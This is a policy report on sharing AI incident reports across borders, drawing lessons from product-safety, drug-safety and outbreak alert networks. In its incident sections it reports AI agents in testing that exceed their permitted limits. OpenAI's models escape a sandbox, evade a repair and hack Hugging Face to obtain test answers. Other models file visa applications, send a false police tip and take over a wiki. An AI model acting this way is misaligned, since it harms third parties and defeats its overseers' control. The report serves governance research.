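# Sharing AI incident reports across borders: lessons from product-safety, drug-safety and outbreak alert networks

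## What AI incident sharing is, and how incidents are reported now

AI incident sharing means telling authorities or companies in another country about harm caused by an AI system, so that they can check for the same problem and act on it. Other fields have done something similar for decades. EU governments alert one another to dangerous consumer products, medicines agencies pool reports of drug side effects through the World Health Organization (WHO), and countries notify the WHO of outbreaks that might spread across borders. AI has no established network of this kind, even though people in most countries use the same few models, so a fault found in one country probably exists in the others.

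An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a public monitor of such events, makes roughly the same distinction but calls near misses "hazards".

The US federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) use a different definition, which does not require harm to an outsider. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's word for AI.) An AI agent is a system that works through a task over many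 steps without a person directing each one.

Two authorities that define an incident differently could disagree about whether there is anything to report to each other. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that the US company Anthropic was testing in 2026. The model could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. Under a definition that requires harm, this is at most a very small incident and perhaps only a near miss, but Hoefer notes that it looks a lot like a control incident as described in the federal guidance.

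Reporting means telling an authority or database in one's own country or bloc about an event, while sharing means passing that information on to authorities or others in another country. A company that sells its models in several jurisdictions may have to report in each of them. This is easy to confuse with sharing, but it is weaker because each authority learns only what the company chooses or is required to file with it.

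### From event to action

Every warning network depends on the same sequence of steps. Someone detects an event and works out what caused it. Someone reports it to a domestic authority or database, which sends the report abroad. Analysts compare it with other reports and judge how serious the event is and who else it could affect. Then someone acts on the warning. For example, a regulator orders a product off the shelves, a hospital stops using a batch of medicine, or a company fixes a vulnerability in its systems. If any step fails, the warning stops, and a delay at an early step delays all the later ones.

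Timeliness is the time between two steps of the chain, so a figure for it means little unless the reader knows which two. In July 2026 another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The company took a week or two at most to notify the police after discovering the tip, but this was more than two months after the tip was sent, and the police complained about the longer delay. Most of that delay came before discovery, so a rule that sets a deadline from discovery would not have shortened that part.

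The underreporting rate is the share of events found through close monitoring that never reached the reporting system. If investigators monitoring a set of hospitals closely find 50 cases of a side effect, and the national register holds 10 of them, the rate is 80 per cent. Calculating the rate requires an independent count of events, and such counts hardly exist for AI systems. A report is complete to the extent that it contains the information needed to assess the event or act on it. A prompt report can still be useless if, for instance, it doesn't name the product involved.

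### The Hugging Face breach

Several of these steps went wrong in the best-documented AI incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and a research prototype that it never meant to release.

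Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, says an internal team had already seen agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff then decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI made repairs by 6 July, believed it had solved the problem and resumed training. Two days later the agents had found a way around the repair, the company acknowledged, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

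The attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The company's own monitoring detected it, and its staff shut it down. On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describing an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agent.

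OpenAI also did not know at first that its own test was behind the breach. It told Axios that it made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials that its own investigation had found exposed. It publicly disclosed the source of the attack on 21 July, twelve days after the attack began and roughly eight weeks after the first internal sighting. Hugging Face's report was quick, but it did not identify whose model was involved, which was the fact a regulator elsewhere would most have needed.

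Public accounts are less clear about whom the two companies told than about what happened. Hugging Face did not name the law enforcement agencies it had informed. The National (2026) asked the FBI in July whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* repeats that statement without further detail.

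The record is clearer in the EU, where OpenAI notified the authorities, as Zaheed Kara notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The notice went to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models. OpenAI had no duty to report the breach in California, where it has its headquarters. Jonathan Snow, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" of the state's law, Mission Local reported. OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and said it was notifying the owners of such services directly. All the notices described in these sources went from a company to an authority, another company or the public, and none went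 from one authority to another.

OpenAI disclosed much more in its technical report on 26 August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, and were still gaining new access there on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published an investigation. Mission Local found that OpenAI had limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs from May, and that they had agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated. Nearly everything regulators in other countries could read about the breach therefore came from the company responsible, the victim, or investigators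 whose scope the company had set.

The affair also brought other cases to light. KQED remarked in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove that nothing similar had happened to them. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Google later did the same. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A count of public disclosures in July would have suggested that only two developers had ever lost control of a model in this way.

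### Who must report to whom

Several jurisdictions now require AI companies to report incidents. These duties fall mostly on the provider (the organisation that develops or supplies a system) and rarely on the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work). The duties described below are those in place in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
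| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | Planned for August 2026; start date uncertain after an amendment |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
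| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New York State | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal government | AI developers | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary; a wider process is in design |

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents, and the measures they are taking, without undue delay. The Act sets no specific deadline, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Companies sign this voluntary document to show how they will comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it in full, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission issued a reporting template in November 2025.

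Lawyers disagree about how far the duty reaches. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face breach fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, while Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future breaches may not be. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) found lawmakers and legal experts unsure how it applies to a model that escapes a closed test and attacks a real system. OpenAI called the unreleased prototype the main driver of the breach, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out that the other model was already on sale in Europe, which weakens the exemption as a defence.

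Reporting under Article 55 has been uneven so far. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. According to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on that episode. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

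Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and filled it with some 18,000 posts to one another. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not reported it. But Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said on the record on 7 September that a report had arrived, according to both The Next Web and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Regnier's statement is the better evidence because it comes from a named official. He would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay.

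The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. In early December, a spokesperson said it had done no more than that and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fischer and Presta therefore overstated the Commission's action when they wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and had opened an investigation. The Commission's next step is still open, though Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

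Article 73 applies to a different group, the providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. They report to the market surveillance authority, the same kind of national office that polices unsafe products, and that office must notify the European Commission. In draft guidance published in 2025, the Commission said these rules would apply from August 2026. The first major amendment to the Act, which the Commission had proposed largely to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, was in force by early that month (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Few if any Article 73 reports are likely to exist yet.

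California's SB 53, the first US law of its type, requires developers of frontier models to notify the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) of "critical safety incidents". Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the public does not receive these documents. During the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Because filings are confidential and the threshold for reporting is high,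 a lack of reports could mean either that no reportable incidents occurred or that they went unreported.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, begin to apply at the start of 2027. They allow less time to report than California's law does but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

No federal statute in the United States clearly requires companies to report such events. A federal process has been developing since October 2026, partly because of Anthropic's visa applications. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it assigned Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how they should do so. The following day NIST, NSA and CISA published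 their ten practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

Under the last heading, companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the three agencies have opened channels for reporting incidents and near misses, and want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write up what happened. The practices are voluntary, and they leave out events in which an outsider tricked or sabotaged the agent into misbehaving, which the agencies do not treat as primarily control incidents.

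Michael's process was still being designed when Hoefer wrote on 3 November. A day earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. The demand for immediate disclosure is therefore much more definite than the process for receiving disclosures.

### The public databases

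People without access to official files rely on two public collections to learn about AI incidents. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which has collected cases since 2020. Members of the public submit cases, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide which to accept and group stories about the same event into one entry. The second collection, the OECD's monitor, uses software to scan the news, sort events into incidents and hazards, and write a short summary of each. The OECD labels these summaries as AI-generated and warns that they do not represent its official views.

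The Hugging Face breach, which the OECD covered in four separate entries, gives an idea of how such a monitor performs. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, and does not name OpenAI, because nobody had yet linked it to the breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) on 28 July, and OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) on 19 August.

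One event produced at least four records, so counting records would overstate the number of incidents. The third record also contains mistakes. In its summary, the agents breached four other platforms, but OpenAI had described the use of one account on each of four services. Its classification note also wrongly names the system as ChatGPT. Such mistakes are normal for a tool that works from press coverage, and the monitor recorded the event quickly once the news was out. But it will miss any event that the press doesn't cover, and it doesn't receive confidential filings from Sacramento or Brussels. The Commission has said that it wants its Article 73 reporting to align with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework. That would give the two bodies a useful shared vocabulary, but it would not by itself lead them to exchange reports.

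### Where the routes stop

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement under the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The agreement does not include governments in the exchange.

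There is no established process for passing a report filed in one jurisdiction to another. The Commission learns of incidents reported to the AI Office, and California learns of those reported to the state. A third country hears of either only if the company, the press or an official passes the news on. Even the EU, which received a report on Hugging Face, was still asking in October whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in Europe, according to the people who spoke to Bloomberg.

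A case in Australia shows what can happen to a country outside these arrangements. One of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. In the older networks, each country names a contact point, an office that sends and receives alerts at any hour. No such list of offices exists for AI incidents, so a company with something urgent to tell the Australian government has to work out for itself whom to contact.

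## How the product, drug and outbreak networks carry a warning across borders

The three older networks all rely on a named office in each country but differ in most other respects. Countries use Safety Gate, the EU's product system, to tell each other that someone has already acted against a product. The WHO's drug programme gathers millions of reports that may mean little individually and searches them for patterns. Under the International Health Regulations, governments report outbreaks they may not yet understand, and the WHO can question a government that has reported nothing.

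### Safety Gate

Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX, covers dangerous products other than food, animal feed, medicines and medical devices, which have their own alert systems. The EU created it under a 2001 directive. National authorities shared information informally at first, but sharing has been mandatory since 2002, according to the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025). Its members are the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Since 13 December 2024, its legal basis has been the General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988 (EUR-Lex, 2026).

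Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, carried 139 alerts in 2003 and a record 4,671 in 2025, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). The 2025 total was more than double that of 2022. The Commission attributes much of the recent growth to closer checks on cosmetics, so the increase doesn't mean that products became twice as dangerous. Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the General Product Safety Directive*, also warn that inspection priorities and changes in the market affect the number of alerts.

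Most of the cosmetics alerts concern one ingredient, a synthetic fragrance called BMHCA that can harm the reproductive system and was banned by the EU in March 2022. Suppose inspectors in one country find it in a perfume and order shops to stop selling the product. That order starts the warning, because authorities must report a "corrective measure" against a product that poses a serious risk. A voluntary withdrawal by the manufacturer also counts.

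Authorities often learn of a danger from manufacturers and online marketplaces, which must report dangerous products and accidents through a web portal, or from consumers, who can use a separate one. A national authority has to examine these reports and decide what to do before they can lead to an alert to other countries.

Each country has a single contact point, which checks that the notification is complete and submits it to the Commission. For a serious risk, the authorities have four working days from the measure to submit it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) lists what the file should contain. For the perfume, that would include the brand, barcode and batch number, the laboratory results, a risk assessment, what the authority knows of the supply chain, and high-resolution colour photographs of the bottle and its packaging. If the authority lacks some of this,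 it has to explain why and supply it later.

Commission staff then have another four working days to check whether the file is complete and follows the rules. If they ask for corrections or more information, the four days begin only when the material arrives. They can also change the alert's category, for example from serious risk to a lower one. The Commission accepts no liability for the accuracy of what a national authority supplies. Once staff validate the notification, the other countries receive it, and the Commission publishes selected details on a public website.

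A complete file should therefore reach other countries within eight working days of the measure. No such limit applies between finding the danger and acting on it, and Alleweldt and colleagues identified delays between detection and notification as a weakness of the system. To warn others earlier, an authority may announce a measure it is still planning if the risk is urgent. The Commission can also alert countries to a product that none of them has notified.

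The receiving authorities must monitor the alerts and check whether the product is on sale in their own country. Under the regulation, they must presume that a product is dangerous once an authority in another member state has decided that it is, so they do not have to prove the danger again. They then report what they found and did, within four working days of taking any measure. An authority that finds the product and leaves it on sale must explain why. If countries disagree about the risk, any of them can ask the Commission for an opinion, which they must take into account but need not follow. The Commission can also restrict a product across the whole EU when the risk justifies it and other procedures cannot deal with it.

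Part of this checking is now automatic. A Commission web crawler looks for products that are still on sale online after an alert. In 2025 it scanned more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 such products.

The EU pays for the alert system, the public website and the portal for businesses. National governments pay the inspectors, who cost much more. Alleweldt and colleagues estimated that market surveillance staff cost the 27 EU countries about €122 million a year, counting only consumer products with no specific EU safety law. Other spending, including on laboratory tests, came to at most 0.34 per cent of staff costs. The evaluation linked this low spending to a lack of resources.

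Each country sets its own penalties under the regulation, and these apply to businesses and online marketplaces. The regulation provides no fine for an authority that sends an alert late or ignores one. The Commission could take the country to the EU's Court of Justice, as it can for any breach of EU law, but that takes too long to help with a particular alert.

The Commission may exchange selected data with countries outside the network, either case by case or regularly under a formal arrangement, if they reciprocate and keep the data confidential. Since 2006, Chinese authorities have followed up alerts about products made in China, and in 2023 they agreed to report within 21 days on action against dangerous products sold online. Canada exchanges data with Safety Gate regularly, while contacts with the US consumer safety agency remain informal. Full membership is open only to countries that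 align their product laws with the EU's and take part in its standards system.

A network built this way would have struggled to handle the Hugging Face breach, because a victim's account is not a corrective measure and at first nobody could identify the product involved.

### GlobalRecalls, the voluntary alternative

The OECD runs a much looser system for the same kinds of product. In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys over fears about lead, and The In-House Lawyer traces the OECD's current work on product safety to that "summer of recalls". The OECD set up a working party in 2010 and opened the GlobalRecalls portal in 2012. The portal is a searchable collection of recall notices from around the world, and it takes some directly from Safety Gate and from a portal run by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

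The portal held more than 24,000 notices from 46 jurisdictions in July 2019, according to the OECD's *Global recalls*. By March 2026 it held more than 54,700 from over 50 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *The scale of the consumer product safety problem* (2026). It therefore reaches well beyond Europe, and its contributors don't have to adopt a common product law.

OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Consumer Product Safety* (2020) encourages governments to use the portal so that they can respond to incidents in time, but it is not legally binding. It sets no deadline for sending a notice and does not require recipients to look for the product or report back. The OECD's guidance also accepts that national laws on privacy and confidential information may limit what governments share. An earlier online system, Prodsafe, grew out of a 1989 OECD agreement on notifying safety measures,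 but New Zealand maintained it only until 1997.

Some countries act on notices in GlobalRecalls. Costa Rica told the OECD that data from the portal had informed 64 per cent of its domestic recalls since 2016, and Australia used the portal to support extending a mandatory safety standard. Costa Rica's figure suggests that a voluntary system can be very useful to a country with few means of testing products itself. The portal does not require countries to record when they look at a notice and do nothing, so it is hard to know how many did so.

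### The WHO drug programme

The drug network grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness, and by 1961 it was clear that the drug could cause severe limb deformities in babies. No international system existed to combine what doctors in different countries had seen. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states, called for the rapid exchange of information on drug side effects, and the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring began in 1968 with ten countries, according to the St Vincent and the Grenadines Pharmacovigilance Drug Information Centre. "Pharmacovigilance" means watching for side effects once a medicine is in use.

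The programme exists because one country may have too little data to reveal a rare side effect. Clinical trials involve relatively few patients for a short time. If a drug harms one patient in 50,000, a small country may see only one or two cases, and its doctors could easily blame something else. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* gives this as the reason for collecting evidence from as many sources as possible. The centre, a foundation in Sweden, has run the programme's operations since 1978.

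A warning in the drug network begins when a patient, clinician or company tells the national authority that they suspect a medicine has caused harm. This spontaneous report needs no proof, and the patient's illness may turn out to have had another cause. National law often requires companies to report, while patients and doctors can usually choose whether to do so.

Each member country has a national centre, which collects these reports and sends them to Uppsala. In *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre asks members to send reports at least every quarter, and preferably more often. They have to use a common electronic format and pay attention to the quality and completeness of the data. In return they get access to the whole database, software for managing and analysing reports, training, and early warning of possible problems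 that the centre or other members have noticed.

The database, VigiBase, held 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). About 70 per cent had arrived in the previous ten years. Removing probable duplicates reduced the total to 39.5 million. Duplicates are a familiar problem for any network that accepts reports from several sources, and they also affect the OECD's AI monitor.

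Some regions contribute far more reports than others. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines, 43.7 per cent came from the Americas, 26.7 per cent from Europe and only 1.6 per cent from Africa. A problem that mainly affected African patients, perhaps because it involved a locally used medicine, would therefore be harder to find than the size of the database suggests.

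Analysts search the pooled reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new or changed risk and deserve investigation. One common method compares how often an effect appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, mention liver failure. If 0.5 per cent of reports on other drugs mention it, the proportional reporting ratio is 2 divided by 0.5, which is 4.

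Chance can produce a high ratio when there are few reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres therefore count a drug-effect pair as a statistical signal only if it has at least five reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. In the example, the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so the pair would qualify.

The ratio would still not show that the drug causes liver failure, or how often. Nobody in Uppsala knows how many people took the drug without trouble, so the ratio compares reports with other reports, not risk among patients. Doctors may also have prescribed the drug mainly to people whose livers were already failing, or a news story may have prompted a burst of reports. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* therefore describes a safety signal as a hypothesis. People still have to read the individual cases and judge whether the link is plausible.

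If they think it is, the centre informs the national centres, and each country's regulator decides whether to change a label, restrict the medicine, withdraw it or wait. The programme does not tell regulators which to choose or require them to respond. Members may share their own decisions, and the WHO publishes a newsletter on safety information and regulatory action, listed in its *Regulation and Prequalification*. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* notes that the public has been able to look up information from VigiBase through a website, VigiAccess, since April 2015.

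The programme has no penalties for a country that sends its reports late or not at all. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution calling on countries to strengthen their monitoring of medicines, but it left the arrangement voluntary. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre is a self-funded non-profit foundation with around 200 staff. It earns much of its income by licensing a dictionary of medicines that drug companies and regulators use to code their data, and none from a levy on members. National governments pay for their own centres.

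Safety Gate would send a warning about the perfume because an authority had already reached a conclusion about it, whereas VigiBase holds millions of reports on which no conclusion has been reached. That makes VigiBase a poor model for emergencies, especially with quarterly reporting, but a promising one for problems that look trivial in any one place. When OpenAI's agents reached the German wiki, the software registry and Hugging Face in 2026, each owner could see only the odd activity on its own site. If all three had reported it in comparable terms, a shared file might have suggested a common cause before OpenAI gave one.

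### The International Health Regulations

Quarterly reports are too slow for outbreaks, and governments have reasons to keep quiet about outbreaks because the news may hurt their trade and tourism. The International Health Regulations are the WHO's binding rules for such events. The 1969 version remained in force until 2007, and by then it required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

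SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The International Health Regulations did not require the Chinese government to report it because it was not a listed disease. The WHO picked up unofficial reports, asked the government about them and received an official account in February 2003. The disease spread abroad that month and eventually infected more than 8,000 people, of whom nearly 800 died. The WHO's members had been revising the regulations since 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish. They adopted the new version in 2005.

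Governments now have to report any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause, so reports cover a much wider range of events. Governments assess each event using a short set of questions annexed to the International Health Regulations. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* (Kohl, Arthur and colleagues, 2012) counts 24 events that the United States had reported on the WHO's secure website by December 2011. Half involved influenza. The others included salmonella outbreaks, botulism, contaminated heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) and an oil spill.

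A notification usually begins when a clinic or laboratory reports something unusual to its health authority. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and, if the event qualifies, another 24 hours to notify the WHO. Together these make up the 72-hour limit that Kohl and colleagues describe. The country's National Focal Point, an office that the WHO must be able to reach at any hour, sends the notification. It also passes the WHO's messages to hospitals, ministries and border posts at home. A government that isn't sure whether an event qualifies can consult the WHO in confidence.

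The regulations also deal with governments that do not report. Under Article 9, the WHO may take account of information from other sources, such as news stories, doctors or another country that has found an infected traveller. Before publishing this information, it must ask the government concerned to verify it. Article 10 requires the government to give an initial reply or acknowledge the request within 24 hours. The WHO then offers to work with the government to assess the event. If the government refuses and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

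This power gives a government less to gain from trying to contain an outbreak quietly, because the WHO may hear about it from someone else and ask. The WHO still depends on the government for most of the facts. It has no right to send in inspectors against a government's will, and a ministry can meet the deadline with a reply that contains very little.

The WHO shares what it learns in two main ways. National Focal Points can read about events on the Event Information Site, the secure website from which Kohl and colleagues took their count. Disease Outbreak News covers events that the WHO decides to make public. The regulations limit how soon the WHO can pass on what a government has told it in confidence, with exceptions for cases such as confirmed international spread.

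For the gravest events, the WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency after consulting an expert committee. The declaration comes with recommendations, such as screening travellers, but countries do not have to follow them. A country that receives a warning has no duty comparable to the search of shops and websites that follows a Safety Gate alert. But if it goes beyond the WHO's advice by turning away travellers or goods, or delaying them for more than a day, it must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

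The WHO funds the centre from members' dues and voluntary contributions, and governments pay for their own surveillance and focal points. A country that hides an outbreak faces no fine. Governments can take a dispute to the Director-General or agree to arbitration, but in practice they rely on diplomatic pressure and the embarrassment a country faces if it is found out.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024, after Covid-19, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate carrying out the regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries comply and a mechanism to find money for poorer ones. They kept the basic sequence of notification, verification and sharing.

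The amendments do not bind countries that rejected them in time, as the United States did in July 2025. The United States had already given notice that it would leave the WHO, and it has treated its withdrawal as complete since 22 January 2026. Before then, the regulations covered all 194 WHO members, plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See. WHO members are bound unless they opt out, but a country outside the organisation joins by notifying its acceptance, so it is unclear whether the United States still has a duty to report outbreaks even under the 2005 text. Argentina has also announced that it is leaving the WHO.

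Of the three networks, this one comes closest to what other governments lacked in July 2026. An AI centre with the same powers could have read Hugging Face's post on 16 July and asked the US government to find out whose model was responsible. But the United States would have had to be a member, because the companies whose models escaped during tests that summer were all American.

### The networks side by side

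The table leaves out GlobalRecalls, which imposes no duties on the countries that use it.

| | Safety Gate | WHO drug programme | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Binding under EU law | Obligation of membership, without legal force | Binding under international law |
| Trigger | A measure against a product that poses a serious risk | A suspected side effect | An event that may be an international emergency; the WHO can also act on unofficial reports |
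| Unit reported | A decision about a product | One patient's case | An outbreak or other health event |
| Centre | European Commission | Uppsala Monitoring Centre | WHO |
| Audience | Authorities in 30 countries; selected details for the public | National centres; more limited information for the public | National Focal Points; the public for events that the WHO publishes |
| Sanction | National penalties for businesses; only general EU court action against states | None | None |

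## Four views on how an AI network should be built

Governments broadly agree that they should tell each other about serious AI incidents. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was published by the President of Finland on 21 September. In it, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission called for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

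Seven weeks later, six governments and ten AI companies signed a declaration called the Paris call, which described results on incident reporting as urgent. The signatories pledged to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI and Hugging Face among the companies, but not Google or Meta.

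The September call doesn't specify who would send the reports, what they would contain or what a government should do when it receives one. Proposals for settling these details fall into four groups. Some people want laws that compel companies to report and submit to investigation, while others want a voluntary exchange that starts with a few willing countries. Researchers and campaigners often trust public monitoring more, and some governments prefer to talk to each other in private. These views overlap, and some people hold more than one.

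### Binding duties and independent investigation

GovAI begins its case for stronger legal duties with how the public learned of the 2026 incidents, which was from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, so GovAI concludes that those rules have important gaps. It says that the voluntary investigations that followed some of the incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

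GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in the EU and the US states. Two of them would require developers to report near misses as well as harm, and to report incidents that their models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A rule that explicitly covered internal testing would have settled the lawyers' dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach in the EU.

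Three more recommendations are about finding out what happened. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation, and the law would specify which data developers must preserve for it. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose AI agent carried out an action ("agent attribution"), information that Hugging Face lacked in July.

To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI would also pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use a report, or not to use it fully, against the company that files it. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had fixed it, and other developers would hear the lessons. OpenAI's agents got around its first repair within two days. A regulator could hardly have checked the repair in that time, but could have asked afterwards why it failed.

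The seven recommendations would give authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany much better reports and spread the lessons among developers. But none of them is about one government warning another, so a government elsewhere would still depend on someone deciding to pass the information on.

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, pays more attention to borders. In December 2025 it brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including some from AI companies, national AI institutes and the OECD, for a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* collects ideas that gained notable support there, but not consensus. One is for international institutions to set up secure channels for incidents that affect several jurisdictions. Another is for countries to make their reporting systems compatible without adopting identical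 laws.

GovAI would require companies to report near misses, while the London group would require reports only of severe incidents and leave near misses to voluntary channels. If AI agents tried and failed to leave their test environments thousands of times a week, a duty to report every attempt could overwhelm a regulator. But if reporting were voluntary, companies might withhold the attempts that came closest to succeeding. The London participants thought that purely mandatory systems could produce poor reports written only to comply with the law, and that purely voluntary ones would miss serious harms.

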